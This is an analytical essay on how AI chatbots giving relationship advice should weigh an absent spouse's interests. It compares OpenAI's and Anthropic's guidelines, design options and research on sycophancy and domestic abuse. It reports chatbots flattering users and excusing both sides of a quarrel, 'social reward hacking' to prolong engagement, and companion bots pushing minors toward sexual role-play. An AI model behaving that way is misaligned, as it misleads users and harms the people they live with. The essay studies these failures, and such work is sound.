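Giving Ruth's welfare more weight could also intrude on her privacy. To judge what would be good for her, a chatbot would need information about her health, her temper and what she wants from the marriage. The developer would then have a reason to collect more facts about her, and she hasn't agreed to that either. A chatbot doesn't need any of this information to avoid calling her selfish.

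### When the absent person is an abuser

A woman tells a chatbot that her husband checks her phone and keeps her wages, and asks how to open a bank account without his finding out. Helping her deceive him would go against his wishes and may hasten the end of the marriage. But if the chatbot gave weight to his welfare and to the marriage without asking what sort of marriage it was, it might advise her to be open with him, and he might hurt her.

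A defender can reply that the husband's interests count, but that he has no legitimate interest in controlling his wife. Hiding money to escape him doesn't wrong him, so a rule against helping to wrong people wouldn't forbid the AI from helping her do it. The damage to the marriage isn't needless either, because no other response from the AI would serve her as well.

This reply assumes that the chatbot can tell who is abusing whom. Jane Doe's lawyers allege that her stalker used ChatGPT to produce reports that described her attempts to get him help as abuse. A controlling husband could also call his wife controlling and ask how to hide money from her, in much the same words a frightened wife would use.

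Wrongly helping a user and wrongly refusing one are not equally bad. If a chatbot explains bank accounts to a husband who is lying about his situation, his wife may lose money, which a court could later restore. If it refuses to help a real victim, she may be unable to leave. It therefore makes sense to give users the benefit of the doubt when they want to protect themselves, and much less of it when they want to track someone's phone or compile a file on them. This difference is a strong reason not to give an absent person's welfare the same weight in every conversation.

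### The loyalty of a confidant

A lawyer doesn't ask whether winning would make the other side unhappy, and most people expect a therapist to work for the patient. Colin may need someone who is on his side. If he suspected that ChatGPT was also weighing Ruth's interests, he might start leaving things out, and the advice would get worse for them both.

Lawyers' loyalty has limits, though. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbid lawyers to help a client commit fraud or to use tactics whose only substantial purpose is to embarrass, delay or burden a third person. A chatbot that followed similar rules would refuse to help Colin defraud Ruth and would avoid gratuitous attacks on her, but it would give no weight to her happiness. A lawyer has a better excuse for taking sides than a chatbot does, because the opponent can also hire a lawyer and a judge hears both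 sides.

Some therapists go further. Ivan Boszormenyi-Nagy, the psychiatrist who founded contextual therapy, thought therapists were accountable to everyone their work might affect, including relatives who weren't in the room. He called his method multidirected partiality, which means taking each person's side in turn. But as a family therapist, he could invite the relatives in and hear from them, while a chatbot that took Ruth's side would have to invent much of what she thought.

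A good friend can be loyal to Colin and still tell him he is being unfair, particularly if he wants to stay married. The objection is much stronger if he doesn't want to stay. Leaving might then be better for him but worse for Ruth, and an adviser who secretly counted her interests against his would be deceiving him. A developer that wants its chatbot to weigh interests this way should at least tell users.

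### Whose idea of marriage

A handful of companies run chatbots that advise hundreds of millions of people. If those chatbots treated divorce as a failure, or every secret as a betrayal, they could spread one view of marriage across countries and religions that disagree about it. The Wheatley Institute, which aims to strengthen the family, would presumably give chatbots different instructions than Harry Chalmers, a philosopher who doubts that monogamy is morally permissible.

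A chatbot can give an absent spouse a fair hearing without taking a view on any of this. It can point out that Ruth might describe the evening differently and still help Colin find a divorce lawyer. Always supporting what the user wants and saying nothing about the spouse wouldn't be neutral either, because it would promote a rather individualistic idea of marriage.

The reply is less convincing about damage to relationships, because someone has to judge which relationships are worth keeping. A young woman whose family wants her to marry a man she dislikes may need help resisting them, although her parents will call that damage. The reply fails altogether if the chatbot must promote Ruth's welfare, because the chatbot would then have to judge whether she is better off with a reluctant husband or without him.

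Overall, the argument strongly supports a rule against helping users to wrong people, and gives good support to a rule against needless damage. It gives little support to weighing a spouse's welfare against the user's in ordinary conversations. Weighing other people's welfare is easier to defend for young children, who have a claim to their parents' care and can't leave, and for anyone in serious physical danger.

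### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks its rules by who can override them. No user or developer can override a "root" rule, but a user can switch off a "user-level" rule by explicitly asking. The October 2025 version includes several rules that could affect Ruth.

| OpenAI's rule | What it could mean for Ruth | Can Colin switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Don't facilitate illicit behaviour | ChatGPT won't help him forge her signature | No |
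| Protect people's privacy | It won't look up private facts about her | No |
| Respect real-world ties | It won't encourage him to turn to it instead of her | No |
| Don't be sycophantic | It won't agree with him about her merely to please him | Yes |
| Don't mislead third parties | It won't deceive her | Yes |
| Don't engage in abuse | It won't insult her gratuitously | Yes, with exceptions such as hateful content |

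The rules against crime and snooping cover the worst ways Colin could use ChatGPT to wrong Ruth. She is less protected from flattery and lawful deception, because that protection ends if he asks ChatGPT to drop it. OpenAI says that using its models' output to mislead others may break its usage policies, but that rule applies to Colin, not ChatGPT, and OpenAI could enforce it only if it found out he had broken it.

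The rule on real-world ties comes closest to forbidding needless damage. It bars ChatGPT from entering into a relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". In one example, a user confesses to romantic feelings for the assistant. In the approved reply, the assistant accepts the feelings as long as they don't affect the user's real-life relationships. In the rejected reply, it returns them and adds, "Don't worry about the others". In another example, a user wants to stop talking to friends who never understand. The assistant suggests in the approved reply that the friends may still care, and agrees in the rejected one that people let you down.

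This rule protects human contact for the user's own good, so it would help Ruth only when her interests and Colin's coincide. If Colin left her but had plenty of friends and a new girlfriend, his capacity for human relationships would be intact, and the rule would not help her.

OpenAI's other examples also concentrate on the user. When someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT's approved reply is to ask when the feelings began to change. It neither judges the boyfriend nor asks how he sees things. When a user who has cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, ChatGPT should offer sympathy and help with rebuilding trust, but shouldn't promise that she will. That example is meant to rule out white lies, so the lack of any reproach may not mean much. When a user says "I hate my coworker. He types so slow", ChatGPT should acknowledge the frustration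 without joining in the mockery, which is a small courtesy to the absent coworker and takes almost nothing away from the user.

OpenAI lists third parties among the people whose likely preferences should guide how a model interprets its instructions. It also wants models that take actions, such as sending emails, to disrupt non-users as little as possible. But a root rule forbids models to pursue goals of their own, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". ChatGPT may suggest how Colin could approach Ruth, but it may never message her on its own initiative to reconcile them. These rules appear to bar ChatGPT from treating Ruth's happiness as a separate goal.

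Either spouse could also cite OpenAI's rule against having an agenda. OpenAI counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a way of steering users. Colin could complain that ChatGPT was steering him if it kept bringing up Ruth, and Ruth could reply that leaving out her view of the quarrel steers him too.

OpenAI added the section on real-world ties in October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* describes related training to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, with clinicians helping to define unhealthy attachment. OpenAI's later changes dealt more with teenagers. In December 2025 the company added principles for users under 18, including a commitment to encourage offline relationships, and in August 2026 it clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers.

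The August update also covered how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could matter when a user describes a quarrel, since a claim like "my wife never listens" is often unsupported. OpenAI's summaries of these updates include no new rule about the partners of adult users.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. It distinguishes Claude's "principals", whose instructions Claude should follow and on whose behalf it acts, from people whose interests it should only give weight to. Colin would be a principal. The document's example of the second group is "third parties in the conversation", such as the other side in a negotiation. Claude should be honest and considerate towards them but shouldn't represent their interests.

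The negotiation example doesn't quite fit Ruth, because she isn't in the conversation. But Anthropic also ranks being ethical above being helpful to users, and being ethical includes avoiding inappropriately harmful actions, whether or not the people affected are present. Claude could still treat Ruth fairly without becoming her advocate, as it would the other party in a negotiation.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". Whether Colin stays married is within his purview. The couple's joint savings are only partly within it, and Ruth's medical history isn't, although he may have good reason to discuss it.

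The constitution also addresses dependence, and accepts reliance on Claude that users would endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Askell and colleagues describe flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Like OpenAI, they justify this guidance mainly by what is good for the user.

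Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement than on fixed rules. Askell and colleagues worry that if they trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule to ask about the absent spouse whenever a user describes a quarrel could have a similar effect, and it would be cruel to the woman whose husband keeps her wages. But outsiders can check whether Claude followed a rule more easily than whether it judged well, so Ruth would find it hard to show that Claude had given her interests too little weight.

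Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### Companion companies

Companies that sell companionship may have quite different goals. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot with millions of users, whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. If developers reward a system for long conversations, it earns less reward when the user spends the evening with a spouse instead.

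A company's internal rules can also fall short of what the public would expect. Knox and colleagues report that journalists found Meta's chatbot rules had explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. They also describe a companion in xAI's Grok app that pushed users towards sexually explicit role-play when the iPhone version of the app was reportedly rated suitable for 12-year-olds. Both examples concern the protection of users, but a company that is careless about children who use its product is unlikely to have thought hard about the spouses of its adult users.

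### Whose interests count in theories of alignment

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of leaving adults to run their own lives. Mill thought that society shouldn't punish a man merely for drinking or wasting money. But if his habits left him unable to support his family, he deserved blame for breaking a "distinct and assignable obligation" to them. On this view, Colin's autonomy doesn't entitle him to an AI's help in cheating Ruth, but she can't object merely because he confides in her less.

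Mill also thought that people could offer a man advice he hadn't asked for, as long as he made the final decision. A chatbot can therefore mention Ruth's side once without necessarily threatening Colin's autonomy, though continuing to press him until he changes his mind might threaten it.

Colin's own wishes may conflict, too. Knox and colleagues distinguish serving what a user wants now from serving what the user wants to want. Their example is giving a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit. If Colin wishes he talked to Ruth more, a chatbot that encourages him to is helping him by his own standards. This reasoning doesn't apply if he has no such wish.

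In *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk, Iason Gabriel and colleagues argue that a user's preferences can change during a relationship with an AI system, so developers can't treat those preferences as fixed. They also warn of "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to win approval or prolong conversations in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. If months of flattery have taught Colin to prefer ChatGPT to Ruth, his preference is weaker evidence that ChatGPT is good for him. Kirk and colleagues treat human relationships as one of the user's basic needs, so Ruth matters in their account mainly because Colin needs people.

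In *The impacts of companion AI on human relationships* (2025), Kim Malfacini considers the risks and benefits of AI companions for their users' relationships, and how design might affect them. Focusing on the relationship gives Ruth's interests more weight, since she is one of the two people in it. But what is good for a relationship isn't always good for both people. For example, a wife who learns from a chatbot to put up with more could be worse off even if her marriage becomes calmer.

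*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) describes alignment as a relationship among the AI assistant, the user, the developer and society. It calls an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them to the detriment of another, for example by serving the user in a way that harms society. The word "disproportionately" allows an assistant to favour its user somewhat. But "society" groups Ruth with people who will never hear of Colin. Harm spread over millions of strangers is different from harm to the person in the next room, and Colin has also made promises to Ruth that he hasn't made to strangers.

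One way to decide how partial an assistant should be is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know which position they would occupy. The philosopher John Rawls called this choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that helped members of a group harvest trees. Those who didn't know whether they would start with an advantage were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst-off member.

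Most adults will sometimes complain about a partner and sometimes be the partner being discussed. If they didn't know which they would be, they would have reason to reject a chatbot that flattered the user. They would also have reason to reject one that took the absent person's side, because they might be the woman who needs a secret bank account. But harvesting trees in an experiment is very different from being married. Researchers could repeat the test with replies to a real quarrel, asking people to choose a reply before learning which spouse they would be.

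## How an assistant could take an absent person into account

Suppose Ruth, not Colin, opens ChatGPT on the evening of the row over the £2,000. She types that he took the money without asking, and she asks for a text telling him the marriage is over. Colin is now the absent person. A developer who thinks his interests should count still has to decide how the assistant should take them into account, and four possible designs would treat Ruth's request differently.

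### Four designs and one message

A limit forbids the assistant from helping a user deceive or harm someone else. A literal reading might rule out Ruth's text, because being left will hurt Colin. "Harm" therefore has to mean wrongful harm, and Ruth doesn't wrong him by leaving. Under this limit, ChatGPT would write the text but wouldn't add a false claim that a lawyer had frozen his bank account. A limit is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but it doesn't stop the assistant from writing a text that is truthful and vicious, or one that Ruth will regret the next morning.

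A weighted sum scores each possible reply with a formula:

U = u(user) + w × u(third party)

Here u is how good the reply is for each person, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the third party counts. Suppose that for a calm text ending the marriage, u is 5 for Ruth and −3 for Colin, and that for persuading her to wait, u is 3 for her and 1 for him. The text's total is 5 − 3w and waiting's total is 3 + w, so they tie when w is 0.5. If w were higher, ChatGPT would try to talk Ruth out of sending the text she had asked for. She couldn't see w, and the values of u would be guesses.

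A procedural rule sets the steps an assistant should take instead of the result it should reach. ChatGPT would say that it had heard only Ruth's account and ask what Colin might say about the payment. She might then remember the two calls from him that she hadn't answered. If she still wanted the text, ChatGPT would write it. With this rule, ChatGPT doesn't have to guess what would be good for Colin, but a model can follow the steps without changing its advice. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret ambiguous social situations, 63 of 72 replies used words such as "maybe" but still favoured one interpretation. The models also sided with the narrator in 13 of 36 stories told in the first person, compared with 7 of 36 told in the third.

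The remaining design appeals to the user's own lasting interest in the relationship. ChatGPT would ask Ruth whether she wanted to end the marriage or only the quarrel, and might suggest keeping the draft until morning. This design is the easiest to justify to Ruth because it serves her, but it protects Colin only as far as she values the marriage. If she had spent two years wanting to leave, it would give him at most a civil tone, which she might want because they would still be raising children together.

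### When the partner may be dangerous

Suppose Ruth also mentions that Colin tracks her phone all day and gets angry if she goes anywhere without telling him. Each design can fail her in this case, because these are signs of coercive control, a sustained pattern of surveillance, isolation and rules that wears down a person's freedom.

| Design | Reply to an ordinary quarrel | How it could fail Ruth if Colin controls her |
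|---|---|---|
| Limit | Writes an honest text | Refuses to help her hide her plans, if it forbids all deception |
| Weighted sum | Depends on w and the scores | Counts Colin's wish to keep her against her safety |
| Rule of procedure | Asks for his side, then writes the text | Invites her to make his excuses for him |
| Lasting interest | Asks whether she will want this tomorrow | Encourages her to save the marriage |

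The limit is the easiest to fix, by forbidding deception only when it wrongs the other person. It also needs to cover requests from the controlling partner. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) warns that chatbots can supply scripts that present controlling behaviour as care. If Colin asked for a message explaining why a loving wife shares her location, a good limit would rule out the message even though it contained no lie.

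Asking a user to consider the absent person's side is riskier when the user has already adopted it. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) includes a scenario in which a woman refuses to let her boyfriend see her location, then decides she was wrong. She wants help with a letter that apologises, promises obedience and says it was all her fault. In some versions she adds that she can't lose him. Asking about his feelings or appealing to her wish to keep him would push her towards sending the letter.

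Chang and colleagues put the scenario to seven models in nine languages and collected 3,528 replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter every time. The other five declined outright in 70% of English replies but 20% of Chinese ones. A sympathetic excuse for the boyfriend could also change the replies. In Hindi, those five models called the tracking controlling in 83% of replies when he said he wanted to protect her, but in 40% when the woman explained that his ex had cheated on him. In English, no excuse made a reliable difference.

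The researchers treated outright refusal as the best outcome, but it may not always be. A woman might want the letter to keep her boyfriend calm while she arranges to leave, and refusing it could put her in danger. The assistant might do better to point out the controlling behavior and ask whether she is safe before deciding what to do about the letter.

### How likely abuse has to be

An assistant can't know whether Colin is abusive, but it can allow for the possibility. Suppose ChatGPT can either suggest that Ruth talk to Colin before sending anything, or help her plan in private and give her the number of a domestic abuse service. The scores below are illustrative.

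| | Value to Ruth | Value to Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Talk first, if he isn't abusive | 6 | 4 |
| Plan in private, if he isn't abusive | 4 | −2 |
| Talk first, if he is abusive | −20 | 4 |
| Plan in private, if he is abusive | 8 | −4 |

Let p be the probability that Colin is abusive. If his welfare counts half as much as Ruth's, talking first is worth 8 if he isn't abusive and −18 if he is, so its expected value is 8 − 26p. Planning in private is worth 3 if he isn't abusive and 6 if he is, so its expected value is 3 + 3p. The two are equal when p is 5/29, or about 17%. Above that, ChatGPT should help Ruth plan in private, even if Colin is probably not abusive.

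The threshold is about 7% if Colin's welfare doesn't count at all, and about 29% if it counts as much as Ruth's. With these scores, the more weight an assistant gives the absent partner's welfare, the more evidence of abuse it needs before it protects the user. Ignoring an abuser's wish to keep his wife helps only a little, lowering the middle threshold from 17% to 15%.

The evidence may also be spread across a conversation. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, worked with three mental health support workers to write conversations about everyday tasks in which a user gives five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The hints came either all in one message or one at a time over 21 turns. Two of the support workers set the minimum acceptable response, which ranged from gently suggesting help to putting the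 task aside. GPT-5.5 met their standard in 59% of conversations when the hints came together and 3% when they were spread out. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 97% and 87%.

GPT-5.5 refused all the requests for apology letters, where the tracking was central and appeared in a single message. It did far worse when a user mentioned trouble in passing while asking for something else. Peart and colleagues suggest that the companies' written guidelines may explain part of the gap between models, since Anthropic wants Claude to volunteer information that users would want, whereas OpenAI puts more emphasis on what users ask for. Their experiment can't confirm this. They also tested the models without the consumer apps' extra instructions and safety systems.

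An assistant could sensibly apply the limit in every conversation and the rule of procedure in ordinary quarrels. If there were signs of danger, it would ask about the user's safety instead of how the partner sees things.

### Training with written principles and ratings

A developer can put any of these designs into written principles and train a model to follow them. Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each of its artificial relationship scenarios and a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's constitution. This method is cheap and can cover thousands of scenarios, but a model grading a copy of itself may miss faults that both share.

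Other training can also undo a written principle. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Only Ruth can rate the replies she gets about Colin. Users may also misjudge what is good for them. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that in an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations, people whose decision-making Claude had undermined rated those conversations positively at first.

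Raters who saw both sides of a quarrel could correct for this. A company could collect an account from each spouse, show both accounts to a rater, and ask which of two replies to Ruth was better. But this would be slow, and both spouses would have to let strangers read about their marriage.

### Simulating the people who aren't there

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced such raters with simulated ones. For each conflict, a language model lists the people affected and keeps the three most relevant. The model in training writes ten replies, some from those people's points of view. A frozen copy of it then plays the user and each affected person, and accepts or vetoes each reply. Training teaches the model to prefer replies that everyone accepts to replies that anyone vetoes. The researchers used vetoes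 instead of adding up preferences so that a majority couldn't outvote one person.

| What the model did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Excused both people when each told the same conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Excused a user whom a Reddit forum had blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Endorsed a user's stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |

These improvements are large, and instructing a model to consider other people did less than training it. On general requests for advice, the small model Qwen3-8B endorsed the user in 83% of the replies that took a clear position, compared with about half for human advisers. Instructing it to consider everyone affected lowered this to 68%, and the full training lowered it to 49%. The great majority of replies took no clear position and are excluded from these percentages, so the 83% is based on only 115 replies.

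The training had side effects. The model became more likely to blame users whom the forum had cleared. When both parties told the same story, it blamed both about as often as it excused both. It also sometimes answered as if it were one of the people in the story, describing its own hurt feelings. It did this in 27% of replies to statements about causing harm, and a further round of training reduced that to 5%.

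Training a model to be neutral worked less well than training it with vetoes. When a user said he had cheated on his girlfriend and didn't really love her, the neutral model replied "Your feelings are valid" and never addressed what he had done to her. The model trained with vetoes called the cheating a betrayal and told him to be honest with her.

Vetoes would be dangerous in a marriage like Colin and Ruth's, where he tracks her phone. A realistic simulation of a controlling husband would veto any reply that helped his wife leave. Someone would have to decide which objections are legitimate, and the method has no separate step for that. The simulated people are also a model's guesses, so a stereotype about jealous wives or careless husbands could end up in the training.

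Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked that the model still followed instructions as well as before, but they didn't ask users whether they liked its advice. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated approving replies about 9% higher in quality than disapproving ones. A balanced reply might lower ratings by less than that, because it needn't tell users they are wrong. But Ibrahim and colleagues found a preference for sycophantic chatbots, so users would probably be somewhat less satisfied with balanced replies.

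### Letting each spouse tell the story

Paired prompts test a model by giving it the same conflict twice, once from each side. If ChatGPT tells Ruth that Colin was wrong and tells Colin that Ruth was wrong, it has flattered at least one of them instead of judging the conflict.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four chatbots on 1,000 such pairs. They took Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, paired each with a version told by the other party, and asked the chatbots only for a verdict on the narrator. They tested both the consumer apps and the API, which gives programmers direct access to the models. The table shows how often the chatbots excused both narrators in a pair.

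| Model | Consumer app | Programmers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

Most research on sycophancy tests models through the API, so it may understate how much sycophancy ordinary users of the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps receive. The companies add instructions and other features to their apps, but Klem and Peters couldn't tell which of these caused the differences between the apps and the API. Their test is also limited for marital disputes because it allows only a verdict. Sometimes neither spouse has done anything wrong and a fair adviser would excuse both, but a model taking the test can't explain that or ask a question.

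Better tests would vary whether gender is mentioned, how the user sounds and how long the conversation lasts, as well as who narrates. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) rewrites couples' conflicts without mentioning gender, which helps separate a bias towards the narrator from a bias against husbands or wives. *SyPS* (2026) points out that a single neutral prompt may underestimate sycophancy, because real users sound confident, upset or eager for approval. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested two models with 2,400 prompts about romantic relationships and found that both became more accepting of the user's premises and moral position as conversations went on. Gemini 3 Flash's moral agreement grew much less than GPT-5 Mini's.

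A test of how a model responds to signs of abuse needs to track its estimate of danger as the evidence builds up. *BayesBench* (2026) gives an adviser model an account of a social conflict turn by turn and measures its beliefs along the way with multiple-choice questions that don't become part of the conversation. An adapted version could check whether a model's estimate of danger rises when Ruth mentions the tracking, and whether its advice changes accordingly.

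None of this shows how the absent person fares. To find out, researchers would need to study both members of the couple and ask the partner whether the user had listened, quoted the chatbot against them or apologised. They shouldn't count every break-up as a failure, since good advice will end some marriages. They would also need to screen for abuse in private before contacting anyone's partner, because a controlling husband could learn from a researcher's phone call that his wife had been asking for advice.

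### Changing the product

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* that changing a model's behaviour can't deal with every risk. Companies can also change the app around the model.

The simplest measure is for an app to show a notice that ChatGPT has only one side of the story, or that it tends to agree with people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which labels warning of sycophancy changed what people thought of the chatbot but didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. A notice may therefore protect the company more than it protects Colin. A specific question about his unanswered calls might do more, but the model would have to generate it.

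Session limits could return some time to a user's family. But a nightly limit is much milder than giving up AI for two weeks, and might not have the same effect. It could also cut Ruth off during the only half hour when she can safely plan to leave. An app could instead make it easy to stop. Chen and Hiniker point to precedents on other platforms, such as the dating app Bumble, which blurs nude images before the recipient sees them. A companion app could similarly block a guilt-inducing farewell before it reached the user. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for time on the site that does them no good.

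A shared mode would let both spouses speak, so the assistant would have to guess less. *SpeakSoftly* (2026) describes a language-model tool that steps in during conflicts between partners to encourage nonviolent communication. But one spouse may agree out of fear while the other is watching. The assistant would need to offer each of them a private conversation first, and keep what they said there out of the shared one.

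A channel for worried relatives would let someone warn a company that a user seemed dangerous or in danger. Jane Doe, who is suing OpenAI over her stalker, had to rely on an ordinary complaint to the company. With such a channel, trained staff could quickly review a warning and restrict the user's account or direct the user to help.

Checking a relative's report would intrude considerably on the user's privacy. Staff would have to find the user's account and read at least some of the conversations, which might concern the user's health, sex life or fear of that same relative. A false report would expose as much as a true one. If a chatbot advised a woman to leave her controlling husband, he could report that she was delusional. If the company replied that it had taken action, he would learn that she had an account and that staff had found something in it.

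A one-way channel would limit the damage. Relatives could send information, but the company would confirm nothing, and staff would read the user's conversations only if the report described a specific danger, such as a threat. Some information would still leak, because a husband whose wife lost access could guess why. The company would also hold his account of her mental health without her consent. Telling her about the report would let her correct it, but telling a violent user could endanger the wife or mother who reported him.
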